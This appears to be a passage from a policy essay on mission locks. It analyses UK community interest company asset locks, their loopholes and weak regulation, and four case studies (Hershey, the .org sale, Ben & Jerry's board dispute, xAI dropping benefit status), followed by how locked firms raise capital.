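*The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* require every CIC to have a clause in its constitution that forbids it to transfer assets "other than for full consideration", meaning for less than they are worth. A CIC can dispose of an asset in four ways. It can sell the asset at full market value, give it to an asset-locked body named in its constitution (such as a charity or another CIC), give it to another asset-locked body with the regulator's consent, or use it to benefit the community, for example by handing out free hearing aids.

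The regulations define "transfer" broadly, covering any payment or release and the creation of a right over property. Bellbird's golden share had a gap because its list of vetoes omitted licences. If Bellbird were a CIC, licensing its chip design to a friend for a tenth of its value would break the asset lock, even though it still owned the patents.

A CIC with shares can adopt rules that let it pay dividends to private investors, currently capped at 35% of its distributable profits. The 2005 regulations also limited the dividend on each share to five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, but that limit has since been removed. Dividends to an asset-locked body are exempt from the cap if the constitution names that body or the regulator consents. A CIC modelled on Patagonia could therefore pay all its spare profits to a charity.

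The 35% cap slows payments to shareholders but doesn't reserve a fixed share of each year's profit for the community. The guidance describes the other 65% as money for reinvestment or for the community, but the regulations define distributable profits as everything the company has earned and not yet paid out or used up, so part of that 65% can go to shareholders in later years. Suppose Bellbird makes £1 million in its first year as a CIC, breaks even afterwards and leaves the remaining money in the bank. It can pay shareholders £350,000 for the first year, 35% of the remaining £650,000 for the second, and 35% of what is left for the third, which comes to about £725,000. The slower payments make the shares less attractive to investors.

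The regulations also cap profit-linked interest at 20% a year of the average amount owed, but they don't cap ordinary fixed interest. Without this limit, investors could avoid the dividend cap by calling their investment a loan and charging interest that rises with profits.

The lock is much tighter on capital. If a CIC buys back shares or reduces its capital, it may pay members no more than the "paid-up value" of their shares, meaning what the company originally received for them. The same limit applies on winding up. Suppose investors paid Bellbird £1 million for their shares, and years later it closes with £20 million left after paying its debts. Investors in an ordinary company would divide all £20 million, but Bellbird's would get back only £1 million plus any unpaid dividend. The other £19 million or so would go to the asset-locked body named in its constitution or, if none is named,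 to one the regulator chooses after consulting the directors and members.

These limits apply to payments by the company. They don't stop one shareholder from selling shares to another at a higher price, but the buyer would get votes and capped dividends, with no claim on the £19 million.

### A closed list of exits

If a CIC could freely change its legal form, its members could get around these restrictions. They could vote to become an ordinary company and then share out the assets, as Halifax's members did. The notes to the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* describe this manoeuvre and explain that the Act blocks it by limiting how a company can stop being a CIC. It can only dissolve, become a charity, or become a community benefit society with its own asset lock.

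Dissolution is by far the most common way for a company to stop being a CIC. In the year to March 2025, 3,832 CICs dissolved, about a tenth of all CICs, according to the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). If a company is removed from the register without being properly wound up, its remaining property passes to the Crown or to one of the royal duchies. The regulator can then ask a court to restore the company and recover the assets for the community.

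To become a charity in England or Wales, a CIC must change its constitution and obtain a statement from the charity regulator that it will qualify. The CIC regulator must also approve the conversion, which it cannot do while certain enforcement measures against the company are in force. After the conversion, the assets come under charity law.

A CIC can also convert into a community benefit society, a mutual business that serves the wider public, such as a village shop or a community-owned pub. The guidance lists only the other two exits, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which registers these societies, sets out the procedure in *RFCCBS 3.7 Conversion from a community interest company*. The CIC's members pass a special resolution, the CIC regulator decides whether the company may stop being a CIC, and the FCA registers the new society. If a member's shares exceed the legal limit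 for a society, the resolution can turn the excess into loan stock, which makes the member partly a lender.

In 2004 such societies had no statutory asset lock, so a CIC could otherwise have become a society and then paid out its assets. The Act therefore banned the conversion until ministers had created a lock for societies. Even then, ministers intended to allow conversion only into societies that had adopted the lock.

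Shareholders cannot get round the list by amending the company's constitution either. Even if they all voted to delete the asset lock, it would still apply, because any provision that conflicts with the regulations has no effect.

The state therefore controls the lock, and a founder who chooses a CIC has to trust future governments as well as the present one. The regulator can set new caps on dividends and interest with a minister's approval, and Parliament can rewrite the Act. The cap on profit-linked interest started at four percentage points above the base rate, or less than 9% in July 2005, and rose to 20% in October 2014. Both changes to the caps made it easier to raise money, and neither opened a way to convert.

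### Selling the whole business at a fair price

The drafters deliberately left a large gap in the lock. A CIC may sell anything it owns at full market value, including its entire business. Suppose Bellbird's patents and factory are worth £20 million, and a maker of luxury hearing aids pays that much for them. Bellbird has received full value, so it hasn't broken the lock. The buyer can stop making cheap hearing aids the next day, and Bellbird can still pass the community interest test by spending the £20 million on hearing clinics.

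The CIC's asset lock requires the value of a company's assets to stay in community use, but there are only weak rules to keep the business or its technology working for the original purpose. For many CICs, locking in the value is enough. If a café exists to raise money for a youth club, the club loses nothing if the café is sold for a good price. But Bellbird's founder cared about what people on low incomes pay for a hearing aid, and a fund for clinics may be a poor substitute.

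A CIC can even change its purpose, though it needs the regulator's approval and must take reasonable steps to tell the people affected. The regulator mainly considers whether the company would still benefit a community, and the new purpose doesn't have to resemble the old one. If Bellbird proposed to switch from hearing aids to running a bus service, the regulator would have little reason to refuse. Directors can also ignore customers who object. *Complaints about community interest companies* (2023), from the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, makes clear that the regulator has no power to overrule a valid decision just because other people disagree with it.

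The difference between value and activity runs through all seven routes.

| Route | The money | The business |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | Stays locked | Can turn to another community purpose if the regulator approves |
| Change the legal form | Stays locked in a charity or a society with its own lock | Can continue within the new form's rules |
| Merge | Stays locked if the other company pays full value or has a lock itself | Can pass to the other company |
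| Sell the business | Stays locked if the price is fair | Leaves the mission |
| Issue new shares | Stays locked apart from capped dividends | New shareholders may gain a majority and replace the directors |
| Dissolve | Goes to an asset-locked body after creditors and members' capital | Closes or passes to a buyer |
| Replace or persuade the lock-holder | Stays locked unless the government changes the rules | Depends on the members and directors |

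The asset lock protects only what remains after a CIC has paid its creditors, so borrowing can lead to a sale that nobody at the company wanted. The Community Interest Company Office's *Asset-locked body* (2019), a post on the regulator's blog, explains that the lock does not stop a CIC from trading normally and meeting its debts. If a commercial venture fails, the company must pay its creditors even if it has to sell assets to do so. Bellbird, for example, could pledge its patents as security for a loan and lose them to the bank if it failed to repay.

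Subsidiaries may be another weak point, because the clauses prescribed by the regulations bind the CIC itself. Bellbird could move its patents into an ordinary company in return for all of that company's shares, a fair exchange on paper. The new company could then sell new shares to investors at a fair price. Its profits would not be subject to the 35% cap, and investors who bought more than half of the votes would control the technology. Bellbird would still have a stake of the right value, but its asset lock would cover only that stake.

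A founder can close some of these gaps with a second device, because a CIC may add other provisions to its constitution as long as they fit the regulations. Bellbird could give a foundation a golden share with a veto over any sale, licence or pledge of the patents, including one by a subsidiary. The veto would protect the activity, and if the foundation consented to a sale, the asset lock would still keep the proceeds from shareholders. The foundation would also be harder to win over, since nobody could offer its allies a share of the proceeds. The combination brings back some rigidity, though, because a plain CIC with an obsolete product could sell up and put the money to better use without needing a foundation's consent.

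### Pay, contracts and prices that nobody checks

Money can also leave a CIC gradually, in amounts that look like ordinary expenses. A CIC may pay its directors, and the *Community Interest Companies Guidance* sets no maximum. Pay should "never be more than is reasonable", and paying directors more than they are worth to the company may breach the asset lock. If Bellbird raised its managing director's salary from £90,000 to £400,000, that person would receive an extra £3.1 million over ten years. Bellbird must publish the figure in its annual report to the regulator, which is a useful safeguard, but the regulator would have to show that £400,000 was unreasonable. The directors could probably point to a larger company that pays its chief executive more.

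An overpriced contract with a business connected to a director is harder to notice, and proving the breach requires knowing what a rival would have charged. If Bellbird pays the finance director's brother £500,000 to design its packaging when a rival would have charged £300,000, it has given away £200,000 and broken the asset lock.

The same problem affects a sale of the whole business. The lock depends on the words "full consideration", but the directors do not need the regulator's approval for a sale they believe to be at full value. Patents for a new technology may have no obvious market price. One valuer might say £12 million and another £20 million, and a buyer could persuade the directors to accept the lower figure by promising them well-paid jobs. A CIC's annual report must disclose transfers for less than full value, but directors who insist that £12 million was a fair price would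 not report the sale as such a transfer.

### A regulator with few staff

Under the 2004 Act, the regulator can investigate a CIC, order an audit, sue the directors in the company's name and ask a court to wind the company up. If there has been misconduct or mismanagement, if the company's property needs protection, or if the company no longer benefits the community, the regulator can also remove directors, appoint a manager, freeze assets or transfer them to an official who holds them in trust. No foundation or golden-share holder in the earlier examples can do as much. Customers who lose their cheap hearing aids can complain to the regulator, an option Delaware does not give the customers of a PBC.

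The regulator hardly ever uses these powers. In the year to March 2025, it oversaw 37,081 companies and received 36 complaints. It opened no formal investigations, and the official who can hold property on a CIC's behalf did not hold any. The office spent £380,212, or about £10 per company.

*We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) argues that this is far too little. The regulator, Andy King, is also the chief executive of Companies House, which keeps the register of more than five million British businesses, and nine colleagues help him with CICs part-time. In 2024–25 the office approved 8,376 new CICs and received 23,202 annual reports. That is roughly 33 approvals and 92 reports every working day, which can't leave much time to check whether a CIC sold a patent for less than it was worth.

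The government always intended light-touch regulation. The regulator's information pack rules out "pro-active supervision of individual CICs", and its complaints policy reserves formal investigations for rare and extreme cases. The regulator will not normally tell a complainant whether it is investigating. Preston reports that David Dawes, a former board member of the trade body Social Enterprise UK, complained that the regulator had misread "light-touch" as not getting involved at all.

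The CIC regulator receives few complaints, and Preston thinks this is more likely because the public does not know it exists than because CICs behave well. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable appeals, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, about twice the 36 that the CIC regulator received in its last reported year. That supports his view, though complaints about street collections are little help in judging whether CICs are improperly transferring assets. None of the 36 complaints concerned an asset transfer, but this is weak evidence either way, because the people who lose from a cheap sale rarely learn the price.

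In May 2025 the minister, Madders, told Parliament that the government intended to integrate the regulator's functions fully into Companies House (*Companies House*, 2025). He expected no direct savings, since fees fund both bodies. Preston doubts that the merger will strengthen supervision.

Weak enforcement matters much less for conversion than for these leaks. A CIC can become an ordinary company only if Companies House registers the change, and the law gives Companies House no way to do so, so nobody has to discover the attempt, investigate it or go to court. A sale at too low a price, however, takes effect unless somebody notices and objects. The CIC is therefore very good at stopping a sudden change of form but much less reliable against directors who slowly give the company's money away.

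### Locks for societies and co-operatives

Since 2006, community benefit societies have been able to adopt a statutory restriction on their assets, the lock that the CIC's drafters were waiting for. The FCA enforces the restriction, and members cannot remove it once it is in place. A society may still return members' share capital, pay interest on it and pay creditors. Otherwise it may use its assets only for purposes that directly or indirectly benefit the community, or transfer them to another body with a suitable lock.

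This wording comes closer to a lock on activity than the CIC's, because it governs how the society uses its assets as well as their sale price. But the word "indirectly" probably allows Bellbird's sale to the luxury manufacturer, provided the society spent the money on clinics.

The bigger difference is in control. Members of a society normally have one vote each, however much they have invested, and their return is modest interest. In a CIC with ordinary shares, an investor who buys most of the shares can usually choose the directors. A society is safer from that kind of takeover but has less to offer large investors.

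Adopting the lock is voluntary, and a community benefit society without it can still become a company if enough members vote to do so. A co-operative, which serves its members rather than the wider community, could not adopt a statutory lock. Many co-operatives have a rule that any surplus goes to another co-operative or a charity if they close, but members who can amend the rules can delete that rule before closing.

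The Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023, which began as a private member's bill from the Labour and Co-operative MP Mark Hendrick, was meant to change this. It lets the Treasury make regulations allowing co-operatives, mutual insurers and friendly societies (mutuals that provide savings and insurance) to permanently give up the right to distribute their capital surplus. That surplus is roughly what remains after they have paid their debts and returned members' capital. Members would choose whether to adopt the lock, but later members could not undo that choice to collect a windfall.

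The Act left the Treasury to create the lock through regulations, but in mid-2025, two years after the Act became law, the Treasury had still not made them. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, was then reviewing the wider legislation on co-operatives and friendly societies. Until the regulations exist, a co-operative's reserves are protected only as long as its current members want them to be.

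## Attempts to sell or convert firms with a protected mission

The weakness of co-operatives' own rules might be part of a general pattern. Four cases since 2000 suggest that a lock holds when an outside public body can enforce it and fails when only insiders or a contract partner can. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a charity from selling the chocolate maker Hershey. The body that coordinates internet addresses refused to let a private equity firm buy the .org registry. The independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's lost most of a lawsuit against its parent company, and the AI company xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation without any public dispute.

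### Hershey, 2002

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine endowed a school for orphans in 1909. In 1918, after her death, he gave the school's trust most of his fortune, including the controlling shares in his chocolate company. The trustee is a local firm, the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. The trust owns that firm under Hershey's will, so the directors answer to a shareholder they run.

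In 2002 the Hershey trust had 31% of Hershey Foods' common stock and 77% of the votes, according to Fox News' *Trustees contest court order blocking sale of Hershey Foods*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has almost the same percentages today, but its charter forbids a sale, while the Hershey trust's deed let the trustees invest in any securities they considered safe. Until the 1980s all the members of the trust's board lived in or near the town of Hershey, but by 2002 only four of the 17 did.

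On 25 July 2002 the trust announced that it had told the company's executives to seek bids. It wanted to diversify because more than 58% of its assets were in one company and a bad decade for chocolate could have hurt the school. GlobeSt's *Attorney General Moves to Block Hershey Sale* (2002) mentions reports of an $11.5 billion offer from Nestlé. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley later offered $12.5 billion, according to Fortune (2016).

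Many people in the town objected, but few of them had standing, the right to bring a case to court. In Pennsylvania the attorney general represents the public in cases about charitable trusts. Mike Fisher, who held the office and was running for governor that year, asked a court on 12 August to require its approval for any sale. On 23 August he asked for an injunction. Judge Warren Morgan granted it on 4 September, and an appeal court upheld it two weeks later in an opinion by Colins (2002), *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*.

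Morgan explained why he wanted to stop the trustees from signing anything yet. A buyer who pays a premium usually has to cut costs, and a former chief executive of Hershey testified that job losses and plant closures were likely. No court could restore the company after a sale. The trustees didn't seem to need the money, since they had told the same court in 1999 that the trust had accumulated about $750 million in income, more than the school would ever need. Their consultant said they had a duty to diversify, but Pennsylvania had no such duty until 1999 and then exempted existing trusts. The trustees also hadn't explained why they couldn't sell some of the shares and keep control.

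Morgan made the trustees wait without deciding whether they were entitled to sell. The appeal court considered only whether he had reasonable grounds for the delay.

One appeal judge, Pellegrini, dissented. He wrote that the deed gave the trustees the power to sell, and that the attorney general could challenge a sale once they had agreed one. Letting him intervene earlier, Pellegrini argued, would make him a kind of co-trustee of every charity in the state. This is a serious objection, because the charity's purpose was to run a school, and Fisher was mainly defending jobs and a town. Morgan answered that the public also benefits from a charity and that the attorney general must protect the interests of both. He thought this was compatible with Hershey's wishes, because Hershey had built the town around the factory and dedicated his fortune to the school and the residents. But relying so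 heavily on one company put the school's money at risk. When the company made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, the Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff told Fortune that the trust was still exposing money meant for needy children to "needless risk".

No court ruled on the sale itself. The trustees settled and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts in a law journal. The judge then lifted the injunction as moot, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it again planned to sell the controlling stake (PLANSPONSOR).

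Fisher had also proposed a change in the law. GlobeSt described it as requiring trustees to consider the community before selling control of a company, while Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale* described it as allowing them to. The law that the legislature passed that November directs trustees of charitable trusts to weigh a major business's importance to the community where the charity works. Trustees who want to give up control of a listed company that the founder left them must notify the attorney general in advance, and he can ask a court to review the plan. These requirements added a legal check on a sale, whereas in July Hershey's independence had depended only on the trustees' wish to preserve it.

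If the attorney general and the trustees are on the same side, hardly anyone can challenge them. The school's alumni association had asked for standing to oppose the sale, PLANSPONSOR reported. In a separate dispute, the attorney general and the trust's managers agreed on reforms to the trust and later modified the agreement. The alumni sued to undo the changes, and a trial court dismissed the suit, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. In 2006 the state's supreme court agreed that the alumni had no standing.

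### The .org registry, 2019–20

The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a Pennsylvania nonprofit, keeps the master list of internet addresses that end in .org. There were 10.5 million of them in 2020, many belonging to charities. PIR belongs to another nonprofit, the Internet Society, which applied in November 2019 to transfer it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The plan would also have converted PIR into a for-profit company.

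As at Hershey, a charitable owner wanted to sell control and spend the money on its own mission, so nonprofit ownership did not protect .org. The sale faced two outside checks. A Pennsylvania court had to consider PIR's conversion, and under its contract PIR needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, for a change of control. ICANN could refuse only on reasonable grounds.

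ICANN asked PIR for more information in December, February and April, according to ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings*. PIR responded to the last set of questions with an updated draft of its "Public Interest Commitments", promises about how it would run the registry under its new owner. ICANN received more than 30 letters from people and organisations with an interest in .org, according to its statement in TheDomains' *Miracles do happen* (2020). ICANN could consider their views, but the letter writers had no vote on the sale.

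On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse consent to the sale of PIR. His office did not supervise PIR, which was in Pennsylvania, but it oversees ICANN, a California nonprofit. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN called the decision reasonable and "the right thing to do", and according to iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* it cited unacceptable uncertainty about PIR's future.

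It is hard to tell how much Becerra's letter mattered. ICANN lists it as one of several things the board considered. Domain Name Wire speculated that ICANN might have weighed fighting Ethos in court against fighting Becerra. Two trade reporters thought the decision would surprise people, which suggests that observers had expected ICANN to consent. Murphy (2020), in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, quotes Ethos's angry response. Ethos had some reason to be angry if a state official could decide the deal by pressuring a contract partner, though the parties had known from the start that they needed ICANN's consent.

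The Internet Society kept PIR after ICANN refused to approve the sale, but ICANN's board said PIR could apply again if the Pennsylvania court approved its conversion. PIR's contract with ICANN could also be renegotiated. ICANN had removed a cap on .org prices when it renewed the contract a few months before the proposed sale.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised in the merger contract to protect the company's social mission. The contract, which co-founder Ben Cohen later attached to a court filing (*Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, 2022), created an 11-member board for Ben & Jerry's. Seven "Class I" directors would nominate their own successors, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter-elected members do. A company called Meadowbrook Lane would designate two more directors, Unilever would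 designate one, and the chief executive would have the last seat.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board could block new products, marketing or uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, had the final say on the annual business plan, and could replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. It owned all the shares through its subsidiary Conopco, but promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of that director's class requested it in writing.

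Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought these promises would last. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The foundation is the company's charity and a plaintiff, so its filing gives one side of the story. The foundation says the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, and that Unilever gave the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. If that is right, the arrangement was useful for two decades.

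The relationship broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In June 2022 Unilever got around the decision by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, Avi Zinger. Ben & Jerry's board had a contractual right to block uses of the trademark and had not agreed to the sale. The directors sued, but a judge refused to halt the deal because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (Just Food). Unilever said the sale had already closed, whereas Judge Morgan had stopped the Hershey sale partly because it would have been irreversible.

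The two sides settled in December 2022. According to the foundation's filing, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. An amendment added $20 million over ten years for Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

In November 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of blocking a post about Donald Trump's inauguration and statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later of forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

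Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation, which the merger contract includes, contain language that could support either side. They commit the company to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", which could cover a call for a ceasefire. They also describe the mission as "nonpartisan", and Unilever could have used that word against a post criticising a president by name.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

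Unilever separated its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept 19.9% of the new company, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says in its filing that Magnum had told investors the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance.

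Within days Magnum adopted new rules on who could be a director, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. Mittal lost her seat at once; Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) says she joined the board in 2008. Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson had to leave by the end of the year. The rules also required directors to sign a code of conduct. The plaintiffs say Magnum wanted to disqualify every independent director, most of whom had served for less than nine years.

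No majority of the Class I directors had requested these removals. Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws, the company's internal rules, and that the directors no longer qualified. The plaintiffs argued that this amounted to removing them. A shareholder of The Trade Desk had lost a similar argument over that company's conversion, but Ben & Jerry's directors may have a better case. The contract forbids the owner to remove them without such a request, sets no term limits, and says the parties will amend the bylaws as needed to carry out its promises. Its definition of an "Ineligible Director" covers only directors in 2000 who obstructed or publicly disparaged the merger.

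On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that the contract's grants of authority to the board were "in tension" with its limits on the directors' power to sue.

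One clause in the contract between Conopco, a Unilever subsidiary, and Ben & Jerry's listed who, besides the parties, could enforce particular promises. A director could go to court over the rules on removing directors. Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman could jointly enforce the promises about staff and a fund for socially minded businesses. The foundation could claim a one-off gift of at least $5 million. But the clause gave nobody the right to enforce the board's authority over the social mission. Only the parties could do that, and Conopco owned Ben & Jerry's, so Unilever had in effect made its most important promise to its own subsidiary.

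The plaintiffs had warned the judge that this reading would make the board's rights illusory, because Unilever would have to police itself. They were largely right about the practical result, but that doesn't mean the judge misread the contract. Ben & Jerry's negotiators had specified who could enforce several smaller promises and could have done the same for this one.

Two claims about missed payments survived in full. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, so a court may still decide that Magnum broke its promise not to remove them. Magnum has not waited for that decision. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that on 26 August Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation entirely. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the new directors had joined the board improperly.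 A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement and that the company remained committed to its progressive values.

The foundation was already short of money. In July it said its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The contract protects this funding only weakly, because after the first ten years the owner may stop contributing if the foundation's activities and performance are no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

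Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum separately for defamation, and both want the court to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that in September Magnum said she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair. Whether or not the accusation is true, the contract's procedure for removing a bad director depended on her fellow directors.

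### Dropping public benefit status

A public benefit corporation has no separate board to protect its mission. Until July 2020, a Delaware company could remove the status from its charter, or merge into a company without it, only if the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares approved. The state then abolished this requirement, so an ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

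Bellbird has 1,000 votes, so the threshold would have fallen from 667 to 501. The foundation could have blocked the change with its 400 votes under the old law, but the holders of the other 600 could outvote it under the new one. The foundation would need a charter clause to restore its veto.

Delaware also lowered the majority needed to become a PBC, from two-thirds to one-half. Supporters hoped that more companies, especially listed ones, would try the form if they could leave it easily. Easy exit is a sensible way to spread the form, and some companies may behave better while they are PBCs, but it makes the status even less useful as a mission lock.

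Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, so Delaware's rules did not apply to it. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from Nevada records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. The change was not widely known for more than a year. Customers and the public had no vote on it, and nobody outside the company appears to have objected at the time.

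### Who could say no

| | Hershey | .org | Ben & Jerry's | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Charitable trust with 77% of the votes | Nonprofit ownership and ICANN's right to refuse consent | Independent board created by a merger contract | Benefit corporation status |
| Who wanted out | The trustees | The Internet Society | Unilever and then Magnum, according to the directors | The company and its shareholders |
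| Route | Sale of the controlling stake | Sale and change of legal form | New bylaws that disqualified the lock-holder | Giving up the status |
| Who objected | Attorney general, local people, alumni | Users of .org, California's attorney general | Independent directors, the foundation, Ben Cohen | Nobody in public at the time |
| Who could act | Attorney general, through a court | ICANN by refusing consent, and a Pennsylvania court | Directors, but only over some of the promises | Shareholders |
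| Result | Trustees abandoned the sale | ICANN refused | Most claims dismissed, others continuing | xAI lost the status |

Three of the four cases fit the rule that a lock needs an outside public body to enforce it. The .org case fits only if Becerra deserves the credit. ICANN is a private nonprofit and was PIR's contract partner, so under the rule its veto should have failed. Becerra may have persuaded ICANN to refuse, but that could work only because ICANN had the power to refuse. KPN's foundation, another private body with a contract, also kept América Móvil from taking control of KPN in 2013, though KPN's board welcomed its help.

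The difference between ICANN and Ben & Jerry's directors seems to lie more in their position than in whether they were public or private. Neither the Internet Society nor Ethos controlled ICANN, and the sale needed its approval. Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, sat on the board of a company that their opponent owned. Unilever and Magnum could act first, leaving the directors to persuade a court that they were entitled to complain. A better rule might be that a lock holds when someone independent of both buyer and seller must approve the change, or can get a court to stop it before it takes effect. An attorney general fits that description well because nobody can buy the office or remove its authority by amending the bylaws.

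But attorneys general have their own concerns and may not use their power to stop a conversion. Fisher was protecting a town's largest employer in an election year, and a small software company with an unusual mission might not get the same attention. Attorneys general can also decide that a change is acceptable, as those of Delaware and California did when they let OpenAI restructure after negotiating conditions.

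These four cases cannot settle the question, and they are not a random sample. Three became known because people fought over them in public, and the fourth because a reporter checked a state register. There may be no court record if trustees drop a plan after a quiet call from the attorney general's office, or if a private foundation informally refuses an offer. A PBC that loses its status with 51% of the votes may never make the news. A fuller count might make private locks look better than they do here, or public supervision look worse.

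The kind of threat may explain the results as well as the kind of enforcer does. The Hershey and .org sales each had a buyer, a price and a moment when control would change hands, so opponents knew what to stop and by when. Ben & Jerry's board lost its influence over several years, through disputes about social media posts, donations and appointments. An attorney general can ask a court to delay a $12 billion sale, but is unlikely to go to court over whether Ben & Jerry's may criticise the president.

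## Raising capital without losing the lock

Hershey's trustees could do without $12.5 billion because their school already had more money than it needed. A company that has no cash and must build a factory next year is in a weaker position. Investors can ask it to loosen its mission lock in return for their money, and it may agree long before a buyer or an attorney general takes an interest. How often a company faces that choice depends on how much it can raise with the lock in place.

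### What investors pay for

People buy shares in an ordinary company for dividends, a gain when they sell, and some say over who runs the business. A lock takes away part of this, so investors may pay less for the shares. Suppose Bellbird can pay its shareholders $2 million a year indefinitely. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the shares are worth $20 million in total ($2 million divided by 10%). If investors lose the power to dismiss bad managers, they may want 12% to make up for the risk. The shares would then be worth $16.7 million, and Bellbird would raise a sixth less from each share it sold.

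The devices differ in what they take away.

| Device | Dividends | Gains on resale | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with high-vote shares, as at Novo Nordisk | Same for every share | Shares trade freely, but nobody can buy control without the foundation | Foundation can outvote investors |
| All votes in a separate body, as at Patagonia | Depend on a board that investors do not elect | Buyers get no votes either | None through votes |
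| Golden share | No limit | A buyer may need the holder's consent to merge or convert | Ordinary votes, subject to the veto |
| Depositary receipts from a stichting | No limit | Receipts trade, but without control | Usually none |
| CIC | At most 35% of distributable profits | No claim to growth in value on a winding up | Ordinary votes |

The discount is not inevitable. Hwang and Lund think that purpose can partly replace shareholders' scrutiny, and that investors may gain stability by giving up some control. An investor in a drug that takes fifteen years to develop might even pay more for shares in a company whose managers can't be dismissed after one bad quarter.

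Investors with few votes can also have more influence than the table suggests. Danone, the French yogurt maker, had adopted the French equivalent of benefit corporation status. It gave double votes to shareholders who had held their shares for more than two years, and capped each shareholder's voting power at 6% to prevent a takeover by stealth. In 2021 an activist hedge fund with a small stake campaigned against the chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, and he stepped down. According to Hwang and Lund, his replacement put more emphasis on profit.

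### Profits and loans

A company that pays for growth out of its own profits doesn't need to offer investors anything, but its profits limit how fast it can grow. If it earns 12% a year on its assets and reinvests all of it, it can grow by at most 12% a year, so it needs about six years to double in size.

Bosch's reliance on retained profits leaves it with less to invest after a weak year. Its operating profit for 2025 was about €1.8 billion, while its long-standing target of 7% of sales would have produced about €6.4 billion. In the same year Bosch completed the largest purchase in its history, a heating and air-conditioning business bought from Johnson Controls and Hitachi for about $8 billion. A listed company might have sold new shares to pay for it, but Bosch used its own funds and borrowing instead.

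Loans carry no votes, so borrowing doesn't change who controls the company. But the lender expects interest even in bad years and may require collateral. The loan contract may also restrict what the company can sell or how much more it can borrow, which gives the lender a kind of veto. A young company without profits or property will struggle to borrow much.

Customers sometimes provide the money instead. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofit makers of generic drugs can get money upfront from hospitals, which benefit from a reliable supply of cheap medicines. This works well as long as the customers want what the mission promises. Bellbird might raise money from public health services, but is unlikely to get it from a maker of luxury hearing aids.

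### Selling shares without selling control

Bosch could issue non-voting shares without weakening the Industrietreuhand's control, but investors would probably want much larger dividends than the charity receives. The charity got €195 million in 2025 for its 94% of the capital. Investors who expected dividends to stay at that level forever and wanted a 10% return would value the whole of Bosch at about €2.1 billion, although its sales are €91 billion a year. To get a reasonable price for the shares, Bosch would have to promise higher dividends and keep less money for growth.

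Low-vote shares have worked better at Novo Nordisk, which pays generous dividends. Suppose the company issues only low-vote B shares and the foundation buys none. To keep the numbers small, this example counts one vote per krone of B capital and ten per krone of A capital. On Novo Nordisk's figures, the foundation has about 1,075 million votes from its A shares and 18 million from its B shares, while all other shareholders have 321 million. They would match the foundation's votes after buying new B shares with a face value of DKK 771 million, about 1.7 times the company's present share capital. The foundation would then have half the votes and 10.3% of the capital.

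Each B share has a face value of DKK 0.10, so the company has room to issue 7.7 billion of them. At a hypothetical price of DKK 300 each, they would raise DKK 2.3 trillion, or roughly $360 billion. Investors would pay that much only if they thought the company could use the money profitably, but the need to keep voting control would not prevent the company from issuing the shares.

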